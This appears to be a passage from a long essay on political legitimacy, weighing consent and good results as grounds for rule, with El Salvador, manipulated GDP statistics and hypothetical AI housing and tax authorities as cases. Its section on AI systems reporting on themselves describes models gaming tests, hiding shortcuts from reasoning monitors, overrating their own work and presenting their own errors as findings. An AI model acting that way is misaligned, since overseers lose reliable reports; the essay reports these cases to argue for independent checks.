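Even a fully informed majority can consent only for itself. A Salvadoran who turns 18 in March 2027 will miss the next presidential election by a few weeks and may have to wait until she is nearly 24 to vote in the following one. She had no part in the decisions of 2021 or 2025, but their effects will determine how much her vote can change.

Defenders can point out that every constitution binds people who never agreed to it. The ban on re-election dated from 1983 or earlier, and most Salvadorans alive today had no say in it. But the ban forced the country to choose a new leader every five years, so the people voting at the time always made the decision. The changes since 2021 help one leader keep power after voters have turned against him. A majority that wants later voters to be as free as it was has reason to keep rules like the ban and reject changes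 like these.

The wrongly detained have a more urgent complaint. Bukele said in November 2024 that the state had released 8,000 innocent people. In UCA's December 2025 survey, 20.3 per cent of respondents said they knew someone who had been detained without good reason that year (*Resultados generales*, 2026). If a man goes to prison for a crime he did not commit, his neighbours' feeling of safety does not count as his consent. The arrests benefit them but harm him, and they have no standing to give up his right to a fair trial.

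A defender could say that the gangs' victims had rights too, and that more of them would have died if the state had hesitated. That may justify arresting many suspects quickly in March 2022. It does not explain why most of them still have no verdict more than four years later, when the gangs are a far smaller threat. Many Salvadorans see the difference. When UCA asked what should happen to people jailed under the state of exception in 2025, including religious leaders, environmentalists and lawyers, 36.8 per cent said the courts should free anyone without enough evidence against them, while 34 per cent would keep the detainees in prison until trial.

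El Salvador's constitution suspends the political rights of anyone a judge has ordered held for trial. Tens of thousands of detainees will therefore be unable to vote in the February 2027 election, though they have the strongest reason to withdraw their consent.

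## Who measures the results

Salvadorans can see that their streets are safer, but no one can observe national economic growth directly. People rely on reports for results like that, and the government that wants their support often writes those reports. If the reports are false, people may sincerely consent because of results the government never achieved. This problem differs from false survey answers, which make consent hard to measure.

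### Inflated figures

To check whether governments exaggerate growth, economists need a measure that governments do not produce. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) used satellite data on lights at night to improve on weak national accounts. Lights generally grow brighter as an economy grows, and a finance ministry cannot easily fake them.

*How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares these lights with official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what a country produces. Martinez measured the percentage by which official GDP rises when night-time light rises by 1 per cent. If every government reported honestly, and their economies were otherwise alike, this number would be the same in democracies and autocracies. It was larger in autocracies, and Martinez estimated that they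 overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent.

That is 35 per cent of the growth rate, so an autocracy whose economy really grew by 2 per cent would report about 2.7 per cent. If this happened every year for 20 years, official figures would show the economy growing by 70 per cent in total, when it had really grown by 49 per cent.

The gap remained when Martinez allowed for many features that might make autocracies' economies give off less light for what they produce, such as having more mines and fewer shopping streets. Its timing is also suspicious. An earlier draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates?* (2017), found a larger gap in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country had become ineligible for foreign aid and so no longer gained from looking poor. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*,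 Martinez adds that the inflated numbers are mostly for public investment and government spending. Outsiders can't check those, but they can check exports, which other countries record as imports.

The estimate is an average, so it does not show which autocracies exaggerate most. It still complicates some of the evidence on premise 2, that good results win lasting consent. If inflated figures led Acemoglu and colleagues to count some failing autocracies as successful, it would have been harder for them to detect any difference in attitudes between people who had lived under successful autocracies and people who had lived under failing ones.

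Elected governments exaggerate growth too. The economist Ho Fai Chan and co-authors applied the night-lights method to democracies and found that popular support rose after governments over-reported growth. An overstatement of about 1 per cent was associated with a 0.5 per cent increase in the share of voters who intended to support the incumbent. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Martinez's research, all governments are tempted to exaggerate, but checks and balances in strong democracies probably restrain them. The summary cites the Soviet census of 1937 as an extreme example of what can happen without such checks. The government disliked the results and executed the officials in charge.

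### Shifted credit and blame

A government can also report a recession accurately and blame somebody else for it. In a 2019 study, the political scientists Arturas Rozenas and Denis Stukal analysed economic news on Russia's largest state television network. The network did not hide bad news, but it tended to blame foreign or other outside forces for it and to credit good news to Russia's own leaders. It was more likely to mention Vladimir Putin when the news was good. The network assigned blame and credit in this way more often during politically sensitive periods, such as elections and protests.

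Russians do seem to divide credit and blame in a way that suits the president, though television may not be the cause. *When the party's over* (2019) describes a survey experiment on Russia's popular annexation of Crimea and the economic crisis that soon followed. Respondents blamed only the government and the lower house of parliament for the hardship, and only the president benefited from the annexation.

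Propaganda has limits, however. Rosenfeld's *The Popularity Costs of Economic Crisis* used data on more than 67,000 Russians of voting age and found that they judged the economy from their own experience and local conditions. They gave this evidence more weight when they thought the media were biased. Propaganda can also backfire. Rozenas, Stukal and Syunyaev's *How State-controlled Media Shapes Public Opinion?* models viewers who are unsure about both a policy and the channel that praises it, and who revise their opinion of both as they watch. A viewer who has just lost her job may conclude from a cheerful news bulletin that the channel is unreliable.

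She can do that because she has her own evidence. A tenant likewise knows how long she waited for a flat, but not whether people in other districts waited longer or whether the city would have done better with its old housing officers.

People can also draw too broad a conclusion from a real success. Schmidt-Feuerheerd's *The Pandemic Was a Global Exam, and Our Country Came in First* examines how Saudi Arabia's effective handling of COVID-19 became an argument for its system of government. The state supplied basic talking points. Media figures and government supporters expanded on them and compared the kingdom with Western countries, which have more international status, and with China, which has a more capable state. Schmidt-Feuerheerd argues that claims to legitimacy work better when the media and supporters help make them than when the government simply issues them.

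The evidence includes more than 90 interviews with Saudi nationalists, intellectuals and entrepreneurs. These people can explain how the argument worked, but they are not a representative sample of the population, so the study cannot show how many Saudis the argument persuaded. The argument's conclusion is also too broad, because managing an epidemic well is good evidence that a state can manage epidemics but much weaker evidence that a monarchy should rule. A city could make the same mistake if its AI system cleared the housing backlog and councillors took this as proof that AI should also decide which children go into care.

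### Display in place of delivery

Officials who cannot solve a problem may still work hard to look as if they are solving it. The political scientist Iza Ding called this "performative governance" in *Performative Governance* (2020). Her main evidence comes from a city environmental protection bureau in China, where she spent five months as a participant observer, according to The China Project's *The performative state of China's environmental governance*. The public was angry about severe pollution, but the bureau lacked the resources and political power to do much about the pollution.

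The bureau's staff worked long hours of overtime answering complaints and did inspections at night. They were careful about what they wore and ate in public, in case somebody accused them of corruption online. Ding argues that officials act this way when the state has little capacity to fix a problem and the public is watching closely. If the state had plenty of capacity and the scrutiny were the same, they would be more likely to deal with the pollution.

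New Books Network's *The Performative State* distinguishes performance legitimacy from a display of effort and goodwill, which can win people over without improving their lives. Democracies put on such displays too, and Ding's comparisons include the United States. The officials she observed were not necessarily cynical, since a person can work until midnight on a problem and lack the power to solve it.

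From the outside, a night inspection that will lead to a fine looks much like one that will not. Ding could tell the difference only after months inside the bureau, and few citizens have that chance. AI could make the problem worse by making it easier to appear responsive. When a human officer writes a tenant a long, considerate reply, the reply is at least evidence that somebody spent time on her case. An AI system can send ten thousand such replies in an hour without changing any of its decisions.

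### AI systems that report on themselves

In each of these cases, people judged the government using evidence that was at least partly independent of it. Martinez used satellite data, and Rosenfeld's Russians used their own wages. An AI system with authority could do the work, report on it and help grade the report. The housing system, for example, might allocate the flats, compile the city's figures on waiting times and sort the complaints. An error in one of these tasks could then hide an error in another.

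Developers train a model partly by scoring its answers, and a model can learn shortcuts that raise the score without doing the task properly, such as writing a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Overseers can sometimes catch this by reading the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. In October 2026, Google reported that in one of its training runs, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this reasoning as well (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, but the share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

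According to a passage from Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same run. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, say from 1,000 to 1,260, the number the model took silently would have risen from 112 to about 459, while the number it mentioned would have fallen from 888 to about 801. While the model's conduct was getting worse, an overseer who read only the reasoning would have seen a modest improvement, and one who only counted words related to cheating would have seen a dramatic one.

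The penalty was probably the cause. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The drop could happen without any intent to deceive, because the training rewarded the model for not mentioning shortcuts. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google uses this case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

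Outsiders know about this run only because Google chose to publish it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also covers independent external testing, but a tester who examines a finished model would not normally see records of earlier experiments.

A second difficulty arises when a model judges the quality of work. The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's jobs and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The models also preferred their own output to better work by humans. Earlier research found that language models favour their own writing over that of other models, but the writing they preferred may sometimes have been better. Epoch's result is harder to explain this way because its staff judged the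 human work to be better, although they were applying house standards that they already knew well.

A model can also mistake the effects of its own errors for findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models. It set their text limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about what the other models could do. Similarly, a housing system whose new online form rejected a fifth of applicants could report that demand for public housing had fallen by a fifth.

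### Trust where nobody can check

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that people trust automated decisions most when they can't check them, which is also when trust is most dangerous. Sahoo calls this the "legitimacy paradox" and imagines institutions that hand decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They do this partly for efficiency and partly because a system that pursues a stated objective looks fairer than an official using personal judgement. In a very complex field, people cannot verify the decisions and can judge them only by the system's apparent objectivity.

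This claim rests on argument rather than measurement. The paper's mathematical model simulates how institutions lose the ability to challenge AI decisions, and the study did not measure anyone's trust. A direct test would show people decisions from the same system, some easy to check and some hard, and compare how much they trusted each kind.

There are reasons to doubt the strong version of the claim, that trust rises where results are harder to check. Millions of people trust weather forecasts because they can check them the next day, and a family refused a flat for reasons it cannot understand may well become more suspicious. But a weaker version would be worrying enough. Martinez found the most exaggeration in the parts of GDP that outsiders cannot verify. If AI systems' reports are also least reliable where checking is hardest, trust can cause harm there even if it only stays the same.

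Sahoo also warns of "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution wins trust by offering people a way to object that almost never works. People can see that the institution has registered and reviewed their objections, but they may not notice that the reviewers are AI systems too. The housing office could truthfully report 5,000 appeals reviewed within a day, but residents would also need to know who reviewed them and how many succeeded.

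### What independent measurement needs

Independent measurement starts with data that the system under review did not produce. If the housing system reports that few flats are empty, the city can check its list against water-meter readings. If the system records that people left the waiting list because they had found homes, someone can phone a few hundred of them to check. Outside data can also improve official data. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* suggests that if observers routinely corrected growth figures with satellite data, governments might adopt better reporting standards, since they would gain less from exaggerating.

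Separate data are not enough if the system controls what counts as success. A system that chooses its own indicators, or that developers train to improve a known set of them, may do well on those and badly on outcomes they don't cover. People outside the system should choose the indicators and keep some of them out of its training. For example, the city might reward the system for short waiting times and separately record how many families ask to move again within a year. The city should also be able to add measures when residents complain about a problem the existing ones miss.

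The number of appeals is an ambiguous indicator because a fall could mean that residents are satisfied or that they have given up. Sahoo treats a falling rate of challenges as a possible sign that people are losing the ability to contest decisions. Experienced officers could help tell these explanations apart by deciding a random sample of cases afresh, including cases nobody appealed, without first seeing the system's decisions.

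Measuring the results requires people who can still do the job themselves. They need enough skill to recognise a bad allocation, time to examine it, and protection from dismissal when their findings are unwelcome. The Soviet census officials had skill and data, but no protection. A city that no longer trains housing officers will eventually have no one skilled enough to audit its allocations. Even good auditors can learn only so much from a clean record, because rare failures may not appear in it.

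AI can help with some of this. In 2016, volunteers in Brazil built a program called Rosie that searched the published expense claims of members of Congress and flagged suspicious ones. There were far too many claims for the volunteers to check by hand. Today's models can do much more. A tenants' association could have one read every allocation the city has published and look for districts where families wait unusually long. Hong and colleagues found that models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that call for judgement, and a good deal of auditing is clearly defined. A local newspaper may now be able to do work that once needed a team of statisticians.

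The association should check some of the findings by hand and use a model from a different developer than the city's, since a model may rate its own work too highly. It would also need the records, and a government that fears an audit can stop publishing them. Rosie could search expense claims because Brazil's Congress published them.

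## Whether good results give a right to rule

Accurate figures would show whether an AI system governs well, but not whether it has the right to govern. Premise 3 of the argument is that a ruler or institution gains the right to decide from lasting consent or from good results alone. To test this premise fairly, we can assume that the results are good and everyone knows it.

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2008) separates the two parts of a full right to rule: the power to create a moral duty to obey, and moral permission to enforce commands. For example, a city might be permitted to evict a tenant who refuses to move even if she had no duty to go.

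### The case that results are enough

In *Democracy is not intrinsically just*, Richard Arneson (2004) argues that people have a moral right to political power only as far as giving it to them produces the best consequences overall. He is applying a principle voiced by a character in Bertolt Brecht's play *The Caucasian Chalk Circle*, that things belong to the people who are good for them. On this view, citizens are not born with a right to an equal vote, for the same reason that nobles are not born with a right to rule.

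Arneson supports democracy because of its results. *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (2003) argues that democracy is legitimate when, over time, it produces better consequences for people than any feasible alternative. Whether democracy meets this standard depends on facts that could change. If an AI system governed better over time than any elected government, Arneson's principle would favour rule by that system.

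But good results alone don't satisfy the principle. Applying it means comparing whole systems of government over long periods, including the risk that a system will go wrong later, when nobody can remove it. The arrangement must also be the best feasible one. If housing officers who took an AI system's advice would do as well as the system alone, the system's good record would give it no right to replace them.

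In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2011) starts from the rights of the governed. He argues that if a jury ignores the evidence, or convicts a defendant because he is a Muslim, the defendant has no duty to accept the verdict and the state should not enforce it. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to have high-stakes decisions forced on them by incompetent or unreasonable decision-makers. Voters make such decisions, and Brennan thinks no one has a basic right to govern other people. He therefore argues that only citizens who can show they are competent should have the vote, which is a form of "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable.

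Brennan's principle does not easily extend from competent voters to a more competent machine, because it is about how people make a decision, not whether they get it right. A jury's authority depends on whether it decides carefully, even if a careful jury reaches the wrong verdict or a careless one happens to be right. An AI system that allocated flats well by relying on some irrelevant pattern in the data would fail the same test. The principle also applies to each case separately. A city could not justify mistreating a tenant by citing the system's average results, just as a court cannot justify a wrongful conviction by saying that the jury handled all its other cases well.

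Brennan's principle only disqualifies the incompetent, so we need a further argument to show that the competent may rule. Brennan concedes that restricting the vote seems unjust too, but argues that it is less unjust than letting everyone vote. In *Rights Theory, Democracy*, Brennan says that the choice should depend on which system, "abuses and failures and all", produces more just outcomes. This is close to Arneson's position.

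### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a more precise account of how good results could create a duty to obey. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out three conditions that an authority must meet:

- **Normal justification:** people act better on the reasons they already have if they follow the authority than if they don't.
- **Independence:** on the matter in question, it is more important to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself.
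- **Dependence:** the authority bases its commands on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that already apply to the people it commands.

When an authority meets these conditions, its command replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons. Otherwise the person would lose much of the benefit of having the authority, as a lorry driver would if she averaged an engineer's load limit for a bridge with her own guess.

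The independence condition protects choices through which people shape their own lives. A computer might choose better husbands than people do, but it matters that people choose their own. Under this condition, the resident whom the housing system placed an hour from her mother could argue that it also matters that she chooses where she lives. But the condition doesn't specify how much worse a person's own choice must be before somebody else should make it.

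An AI system might also fail the dependence condition. If developers trained a housing system only to shorten the waiting list, it would not be designed to weigh tenants' reasons for wanting one flat rather than another, even if tenants benefited from its decisions.

Many critics think the theory leaves something out. In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Raz responds to the complaint that political authority needs a special bond between rulers and ruled. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification condition is the wrong test for democracies. To see why someone might think so, suppose Denmark could run its neighbours' pension systems better than they do. A German pensioner might do well to copy Danish rules, but it would be odd if that alone gave her a duty to obey Danish officials.

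### Experts and bosses

Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor's expertise gives a patient good reason to take the doctor's advice, but the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that those people should therefore rule. As he puts it, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" The same question would apply to an AI system that knew more than any human expert.

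Estlund argues that nobody has authority over others without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. A mistaken view can still qualify. If Catholic doctrine were true and the pope knew God's will, atheists would be wrong, but the pope would still have no right to rule them, because they could reasonably doubt that he knew it. A Nazi's objections do not count, because they depend on denying other people's equality. Since reasonable people will always disagree about who is wise, no ranking of citizens by political wisdom can give the top group the right to rule.

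Estlund denies that this argument also defeats democracy, though people can reasonably doubt the merits of majority rule too. He argues that majority rule subjects people to whoever wins a particular vote, while epistocracy formally and permanently subjects some people to certain others. That additional inequality needs its own justification, and without one nobody has the extra power.

The argument applies less clearly to machines. Ranking an AI system above every citizen does not rank any citizen above another. In some fields, people may also stop disagreeing about who the expert is. No reasonable person now denies that computers play better chess than people, and if an AI system were as plainly superior at detecting tax errors, a justification based on its skill might pass Estlund's test. Such a justification would still fail where people disagree about what counts as a good result, as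 they do about who most needs a flat.

Estlund still gives results some weight. If only a fair procedure mattered, a country could settle its laws by flipping a coin, since nobody would have any more influence than anyone else. Few people would accept this, and Estlund infers that most people expect democracy to make better decisions than chance would.

### Equality, domination and guardians

Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, objects to expert rule on grounds of equality. As Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Christiano holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognise. Citizens disagree about justice, and an equal vote shows publicly that each person's judgement counts. Even if an expert ruler gave everyone's interests equal weight, people whose judgement it overruled might be unable to tell.

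A defender of AI authority could reply that an AI system would treat citizens equally, since none of them would have a say. But somebody has to choose the system's aims. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that if the values built into an AI system coerce its users, the main coercer is the person or organisation that chose those values. Citizens would then have less say than the system's developers. Even if no human influenced the system, people could still complain that they had no part in governing their own society.

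The strength of Christiano's argument may depend on how deeply people disagree. The political theorist Laura Valentini argues that justice itself requires democracy where reasonable people disagree deeply about justice, but that democracy is valuable only as a means, if at all, where that disagreement is thin. On this view, it would be easier to justify AI authority over collecting an agreed tax than over deciding who should pay more.

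The philosopher Philip Pettit objects even to a ruler whose aims everyone shares. A slave whose kind master lets him do almost anything he likes is still not free, because he depends on the master's goodwill. Pettit (2026) traces this idea to Roman thought in *Domination and Subordination*. To be free, a person needs protection from anyone's uncontrolled power to interfere, even if nobody ever uses it. The state must have some power to interfere, but Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that its coercion does not dominate people who share equally in democratic control over it. On this view, an AI system that nobody could overrule would dominate the people it governed, even if it governed well.

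An instrumentalist can answer that the kind master is objectionable because he might change his mind, or die and leave the slave to a crueller son. That risk would be smaller with an AI system that was certain never to change. Most people would think the slave was wronged even if his master were certain to stay kind, but the example may mislead them, because they may also be reacting to one human being owning another.

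Estlund warns in another paper that a right to be subject only to one's own will "would also be a right against democracy", since people who lose a vote must obey the winners. Pettit can answer that people who lose a vote can still have an equal share of control. But this answer makes the objection to AI rule depend on how much control citizens have now. A voter in a country where money buys most elections has less control to lose than Pettit's ideal citizen.

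The political scientist Robert Dahl argued more practically against "guardianship", the rule of a class of people with superior knowledge. According to Rost, Dahl held that guardians would need more knowledge and virtue than anyone could realistically have, and that no group had shown itself competent. Better AI could weaken this objection more than the others, because a superintelligent system might well have the knowledge. Its virtue would be harder to establish, since good conduct under supervision is limited evidence of how a system would behave unsupervised.

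### When elected governments fail badly

These objections may seem attractive only because most people who write about them live under reasonably good governments. Suppose an elected government runs its water system so badly that 10,000 children die every year, and that an AI authority would save them. It would be hard to justify to the children's parents that an equal vote mattered more than those lives.

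This is a strong argument for letting the AI system run the waterworks, but it may not show that the system has a right to rule. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government was plainly illegitimate. The police were still justified in enforcing the law against murder because this prevented murders, but it did not make the government any more legitimate.

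If the deaths justify the AI's authority, that authority should cover water and little else, and the case for it weakens once the water is safe. A right to rule would have neither of these built-in limits. It also matters why the government did not take the system's advice. If it had been willing to, people could have had clean water without losing their votes.

Those who value democracy for its own sake should admit that a large enough difference in results can outweigh that value. Arneson's view also has a drawback, because it implies that people who lose their say to a better ruler have nothing to complain about.

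### Whether consent closes the gap

Consent might confer a right to decide, even if results alone do not. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that writers on automated decisions often confuse legitimacy with public acceptance, or with qualities such as accuracy and fairness. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask who holds power, how they use it and what they use it for. Accuracy and good aims help to answer the last two questions but not the first, since skill at investing does not entitle anyone to run a friend's finances.

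Public acceptance does not settle who should hold power either, because the public can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think such mistakes are especially likely with automated systems, because people stop questioning a system they use every day, computers seem objective, and companies often keep the details secret. They still see some value in measuring acceptance, because a loss of public support can force an organisation to change.

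Consent differs from acceptance because it changes what other people are permitted to do. If a surgeon operates on a patient without asking, the patient may be delighted with the outcome and still not have consented. Similarly, the fact that residents are pleased with their flats does not mean they agreed to let an AI system choose their homes.

Stone and Mittelstadt say that valid consent must be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that an automated system is making decisions about them, and many would struggle to understand how it works even with a good explanation. They may also have no reasonable alternative, especially if they are poor. A tenant without savings, for example, cannot turn down a flat and rent privately instead. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify low-stakes uses but is a poor basis for high-stakes ones.

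For standing authority, consent must also be revocable, and revoking it may become harder as AI systems improve. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on conditional authorisation, and asks who would be "qualified to resist a judgment deemed superintelligent". Any reason for withdrawing consent might look like a mistake that the system should correct. This worry is too strong in principle, because a patient can refuse the best treatment without claiming to know more medicine than the doctor, and a community could take back a decision because it wants to make that decision itself. People who proposed this might still find it hard to persuade their neighbours.

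A majority can consent only for itself, as with Bukele's voters. If 95 per cent of residents freely accept the housing system, the other 5 per cent still have not consented to it. Those residents could keep a human officer for their own cases, but nobody can opt out of a tax system. Stone and Mittelstadt therefore favour democratic authorisation for many systems. Under this arrangement, citizens have equal influence over the institutions that set general limits, and experts settle the technical details, much as a legislature regulates insurers without setting each premium. A citizen who loses the vote has still had an equal say, though that is different from having consented.

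Raz gives consent a much smaller role. As Kirby explains, Raz thinks that people can validly consent only to an authority that is already legitimate or very nearly so. In his view, consent can express trust and occasionally make a nearly legitimate authority legitimate. If Raz is right, the argument from consent has little force of its own, because an AI system would need to meet the three conditions anyway.

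### What a public could authorise an AI system to do

Erman and Furendal (2023), in *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, accept some AI decision-making but deny that good outcomes are enough to make it legitimate. They distinguish an authorised entity, such as a parliament, which citizens empower directly, from a mandated entity, such as a welfare agency, which receives its power from an authorised one. They argue that legitimacy requires a chain of authorisation leading back to the people whom the decisions affect. They therefore regard the European Union's AI rules as legitimate, but not Microsoft's similar-sounding principles.

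An AI system could perhaps be a mandated entity, for instance by deciding welfare claims under an existing law. Erman and Furendal argue that it could not be an authorised entity, even if it made better decisions than a parliament. They see democracy as a form of self-determination, in which the people bound by the rules help set their society's aims as equals.

Citizens could try to make an AI system's authority legitimate by voting for it, just as they elect representatives. Erman and Furendal object that such a vote assumes somebody has already set the agenda, which citizens should shape together. This objection is incomplete, because elected politicians also take up questions that voters never discussed. The difference may be that voters can remove politicians, and that politicians have to live under the laws they pass. Voters could give an AI system a fixed term, but it would not have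 to live under its own laws, such as by paying the taxes it set.

Their argument will not convince Arneson, since it assumes that legitimacy requires some democracy. It also depends on a clear line between setting aims and carrying them out. If a law tells a housing system to help those in "greatest need", the system must decide whose need is greatest, which is partly a policy choice. Stone and Mittelstadt describe how American judges used a risk score called COMPAS in deciding whether to detain people before trial. This gave the company that designed the score some influence over people's liberty, and Stone and Mittelstadt regard that influence as a new power that needs its own justification.

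### Whether people must understand their rulers

Philosophers developed these theories for human rulers. Rost argues that the theories therefore assume "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar powers of understanding. The philosopher John Rawls wanted citizens to be able to follow the justification for political power. Pettit requires that people be able to tell when interference is arbitrary, and Raz requires that they be able to judge an authority's record.

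Rost tests these assumptions on an imagined superintelligent system that has a limited constitutional role and that humans have the formal power to override. The system fails four of six tests in ways that better engineering alone would not fix. Rost thinks philosophers need new theories for two of them, legitimacy and non-domination.

Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. The COMPAS score was opaque because the company kept its method secret, and publishing the method would have fixed that. A superintelligent system's reasoning might be incomprehensible even to people who could inspect all of it.

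People often have good reason to rely on things they do not understand. Doctors do not fully know how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder, but they prescribe it because trials show that it does. Rost accepts that Raz's theory requires only a track record that people can assess.

Rawls may not demand much more. Stone and Mittelstadt point out that he required public reasons for the basic structure of society and thought that many political questions, perhaps most, lay outside it. On that view, citizens would need to understand the case for giving an AI system its role, but not the reasoning behind every decision it makes. An independently checked track record could be part of that case. Rost's claim that a system fails Rawls's test if its reasoning is incomprehensible therefore seems too strong for a system with a narrow job.

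Rost has a better argument, which is that a very capable system's record may be hard to assess. The system may change the world so much that nobody can tell what would have happened without it. It may also predict how people will judge it and influence the measures they use. People would then need to know whether those measures capture what they care about, and they might have no way to find out except by relying on the system.

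An AI system's record is harder to judge for some tasks than for others. A city can compare a district that has an AI housing system with one that doesn't, and a resident knows better than any machine how living an hour from her mother affects her. But if a system's job is to prevent wars, fifty years of peace might be due to its skill or to luck. People can judge a record when results come often and soon, and when there is something to compare them with. This takes much less understanding than doing the job themselves would.

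Raz is also unclear about whether people must be able to judge the record, and Kirby finds passages supporting each view. In 2006 Raz wrote that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", but elsewhere he defends a government's authority over people whose beliefs prevent them from recognising it, such as Nazis and religious extremists. Kirby argues that Raz cannot hold both views. If legitimacy must be knowable, a system whose record nobody could assess would have no authority, however well it governed. If it need not be knowable, the system might have authority, but people would have no way of knowing that they should obey it.

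A person cannot tell from a system's record, however excellent, whether it made a mistake in her case. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that decisions without an understandable justification look arbitrary even when they are correct. This concerns perceived legitimacy, but she also needs the reasons for a decision in order to appeal it. She has to know which facts and rules decided her case and be able to show if one of them was wrong, but she does not have to follow every calculation.

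Rost considers the objection that a ruler beyond human understanding could never pass tests taken from democratic theory, and replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions, such as central banks and sentencing software. This is only a partial answer. People can understand all those institutions reasonably well, so their results cannot show whether the tests would be fair to a good ruler that people could not understand.

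### An AI tax authority that is always right

Suppose an AI tax authority never makes a mistake. A café owner calculates that she owes £9,000, but the system puts the figure at £11,400. In the first version of the case, parliament writes the tax law and can replace the system, which only works out what each person owes. Taxpayers can also appeal.

On Raz's theory, the system has authority over her because she already has good reason to pay her fair share, the system identifies that share better than she can, and doing her own tax calculation is not an important part of shaping her life. She should therefore pay the full £11,400. If she split the difference and paid £10,200, she would be £1,200 short. Estlund would not accept the system's accuracy as enough by itself, but he has no objection here because parliament has authorised the system and no reasonable person could dispute its record.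 Pettit has no objection either, provided citizens share control of parliament equally.

In the second version, nobody can overrule or remove the system. It still correctly charges the café owner £11,400. Raz's verdict stays the same if people can know that the system is reliable. Pettit's verdict changes completely, because the café owner now depends on a power that she and her fellow citizens do not control. The system probably fails Estlund's test too, because a reasonable citizen could accept all its arithmetic and still object to binding every future parliament.

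In the third version, the irremovable system also writes the tax law, and it is right about what justice requires as well as about the calculations. Someone who thinks it taxes inheritances too lightly must then be wrong, but she may be reasonable, so her objection counts on Estlund's view. On Raz's theory, the answer depends on whether people must be able to know that the system is right.

| Version of the tax authority | Raz | Estlund | Pettit |
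|---|---|---|---|
| Applies parliament's law, and parliament can remove it | Has authority | Has authority | Does not dominate, if citizens share control equally |
| Applies parliament's law, and nobody can remove it | Has authority, if people can know it is reliable | Probably lacks authority | Dominates |
| Writes the law too, and nobody can remove it | Has authority only if people need not be able to know it is right | Lacks authority | Dominates |

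The café owner's bill is the same in the first two versions, so the system's results cannot explain why Pettit treats them differently. An instrumentalist can still distinguish them, because Arneson's principle counts all the consequences, not just the bill. These include the risk that a system which has always been right will one day be wrong. Removing parliament's power to replace the system would make that risk worse and would not improve any tax bill. Even on Arneson's view, a perfect record would justify making the system irremovable only if parliament were likely to misuse its power to remove it.

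## How people respond when machines decide

The café owner might have a duty to obey an AI tax authority even if she refuses to believe it is entitled to tax her. Whether people would accept such an authority is a question about perceived legitimacy. Researchers study this with survey experiments in which people read about the same kind of public decision made by different decision-makers.

### Officials, AI systems or both

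An early experiment, Starke and Lünich's *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), gave each of 572 people in Germany one of three descriptions of who sets the European Union's budget: EU politicians alone, an AI system alone, or both together. People thought that politicians alone gave citizens the most say. They saw no difference between politicians alone and politicians with AI in the quality of the process or its expected results, but they tended to regard an AI system deciding alone as illegitimate. The experiment took place more than two years before ChatGPT, so few of them can have had much experience with a capable AI system.

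In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) later studied where to build wind turbines, a decision Germans were already arguing about. In the summer of 2022, they had 1,205 people read about one of two procedures. In one, an AI system proposed sites using technical data and data on local acceptance of turbines. In the other, a council of citizens proposed them. A regional authority had the final say in both. People thought the procedure with AI gave them less influence, by 0.23 points on a five-point scale. There was no detectable difference in how fair they found the process, how well they expected it to work, or whether they accepted the decision.

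Even the small gap in influence may have little to do with AI, because German planners do not routinely use citizens' councils, and the AI system might have looked no worse than an ordinary planning office. People's views on wind power mattered far more than who proposed the sites. Someone whose attitude to wind power was one point more favourable was about 0.9 points more accepting of the decision, much as Esaiasson and colleagues would have predicted. Half the participants also read a minister's statement that presented energy as a matter of national security, but this did not make them more willing to accept AI.

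The most informative recent experiment also looked at what people know about a system's risks. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, showed 1,198 people in Britain short texts about tax, welfare benefits and bail. Some texts described how officials do the work now, and others described an AI system doing it and the benefits this would bring. A third group of texts listed the same benefits but added one risk:

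- **Dependency:** the state might lose the staff and skills to manage without AI.
- **Contestability:** people might not be able to challenge the system's decisions.
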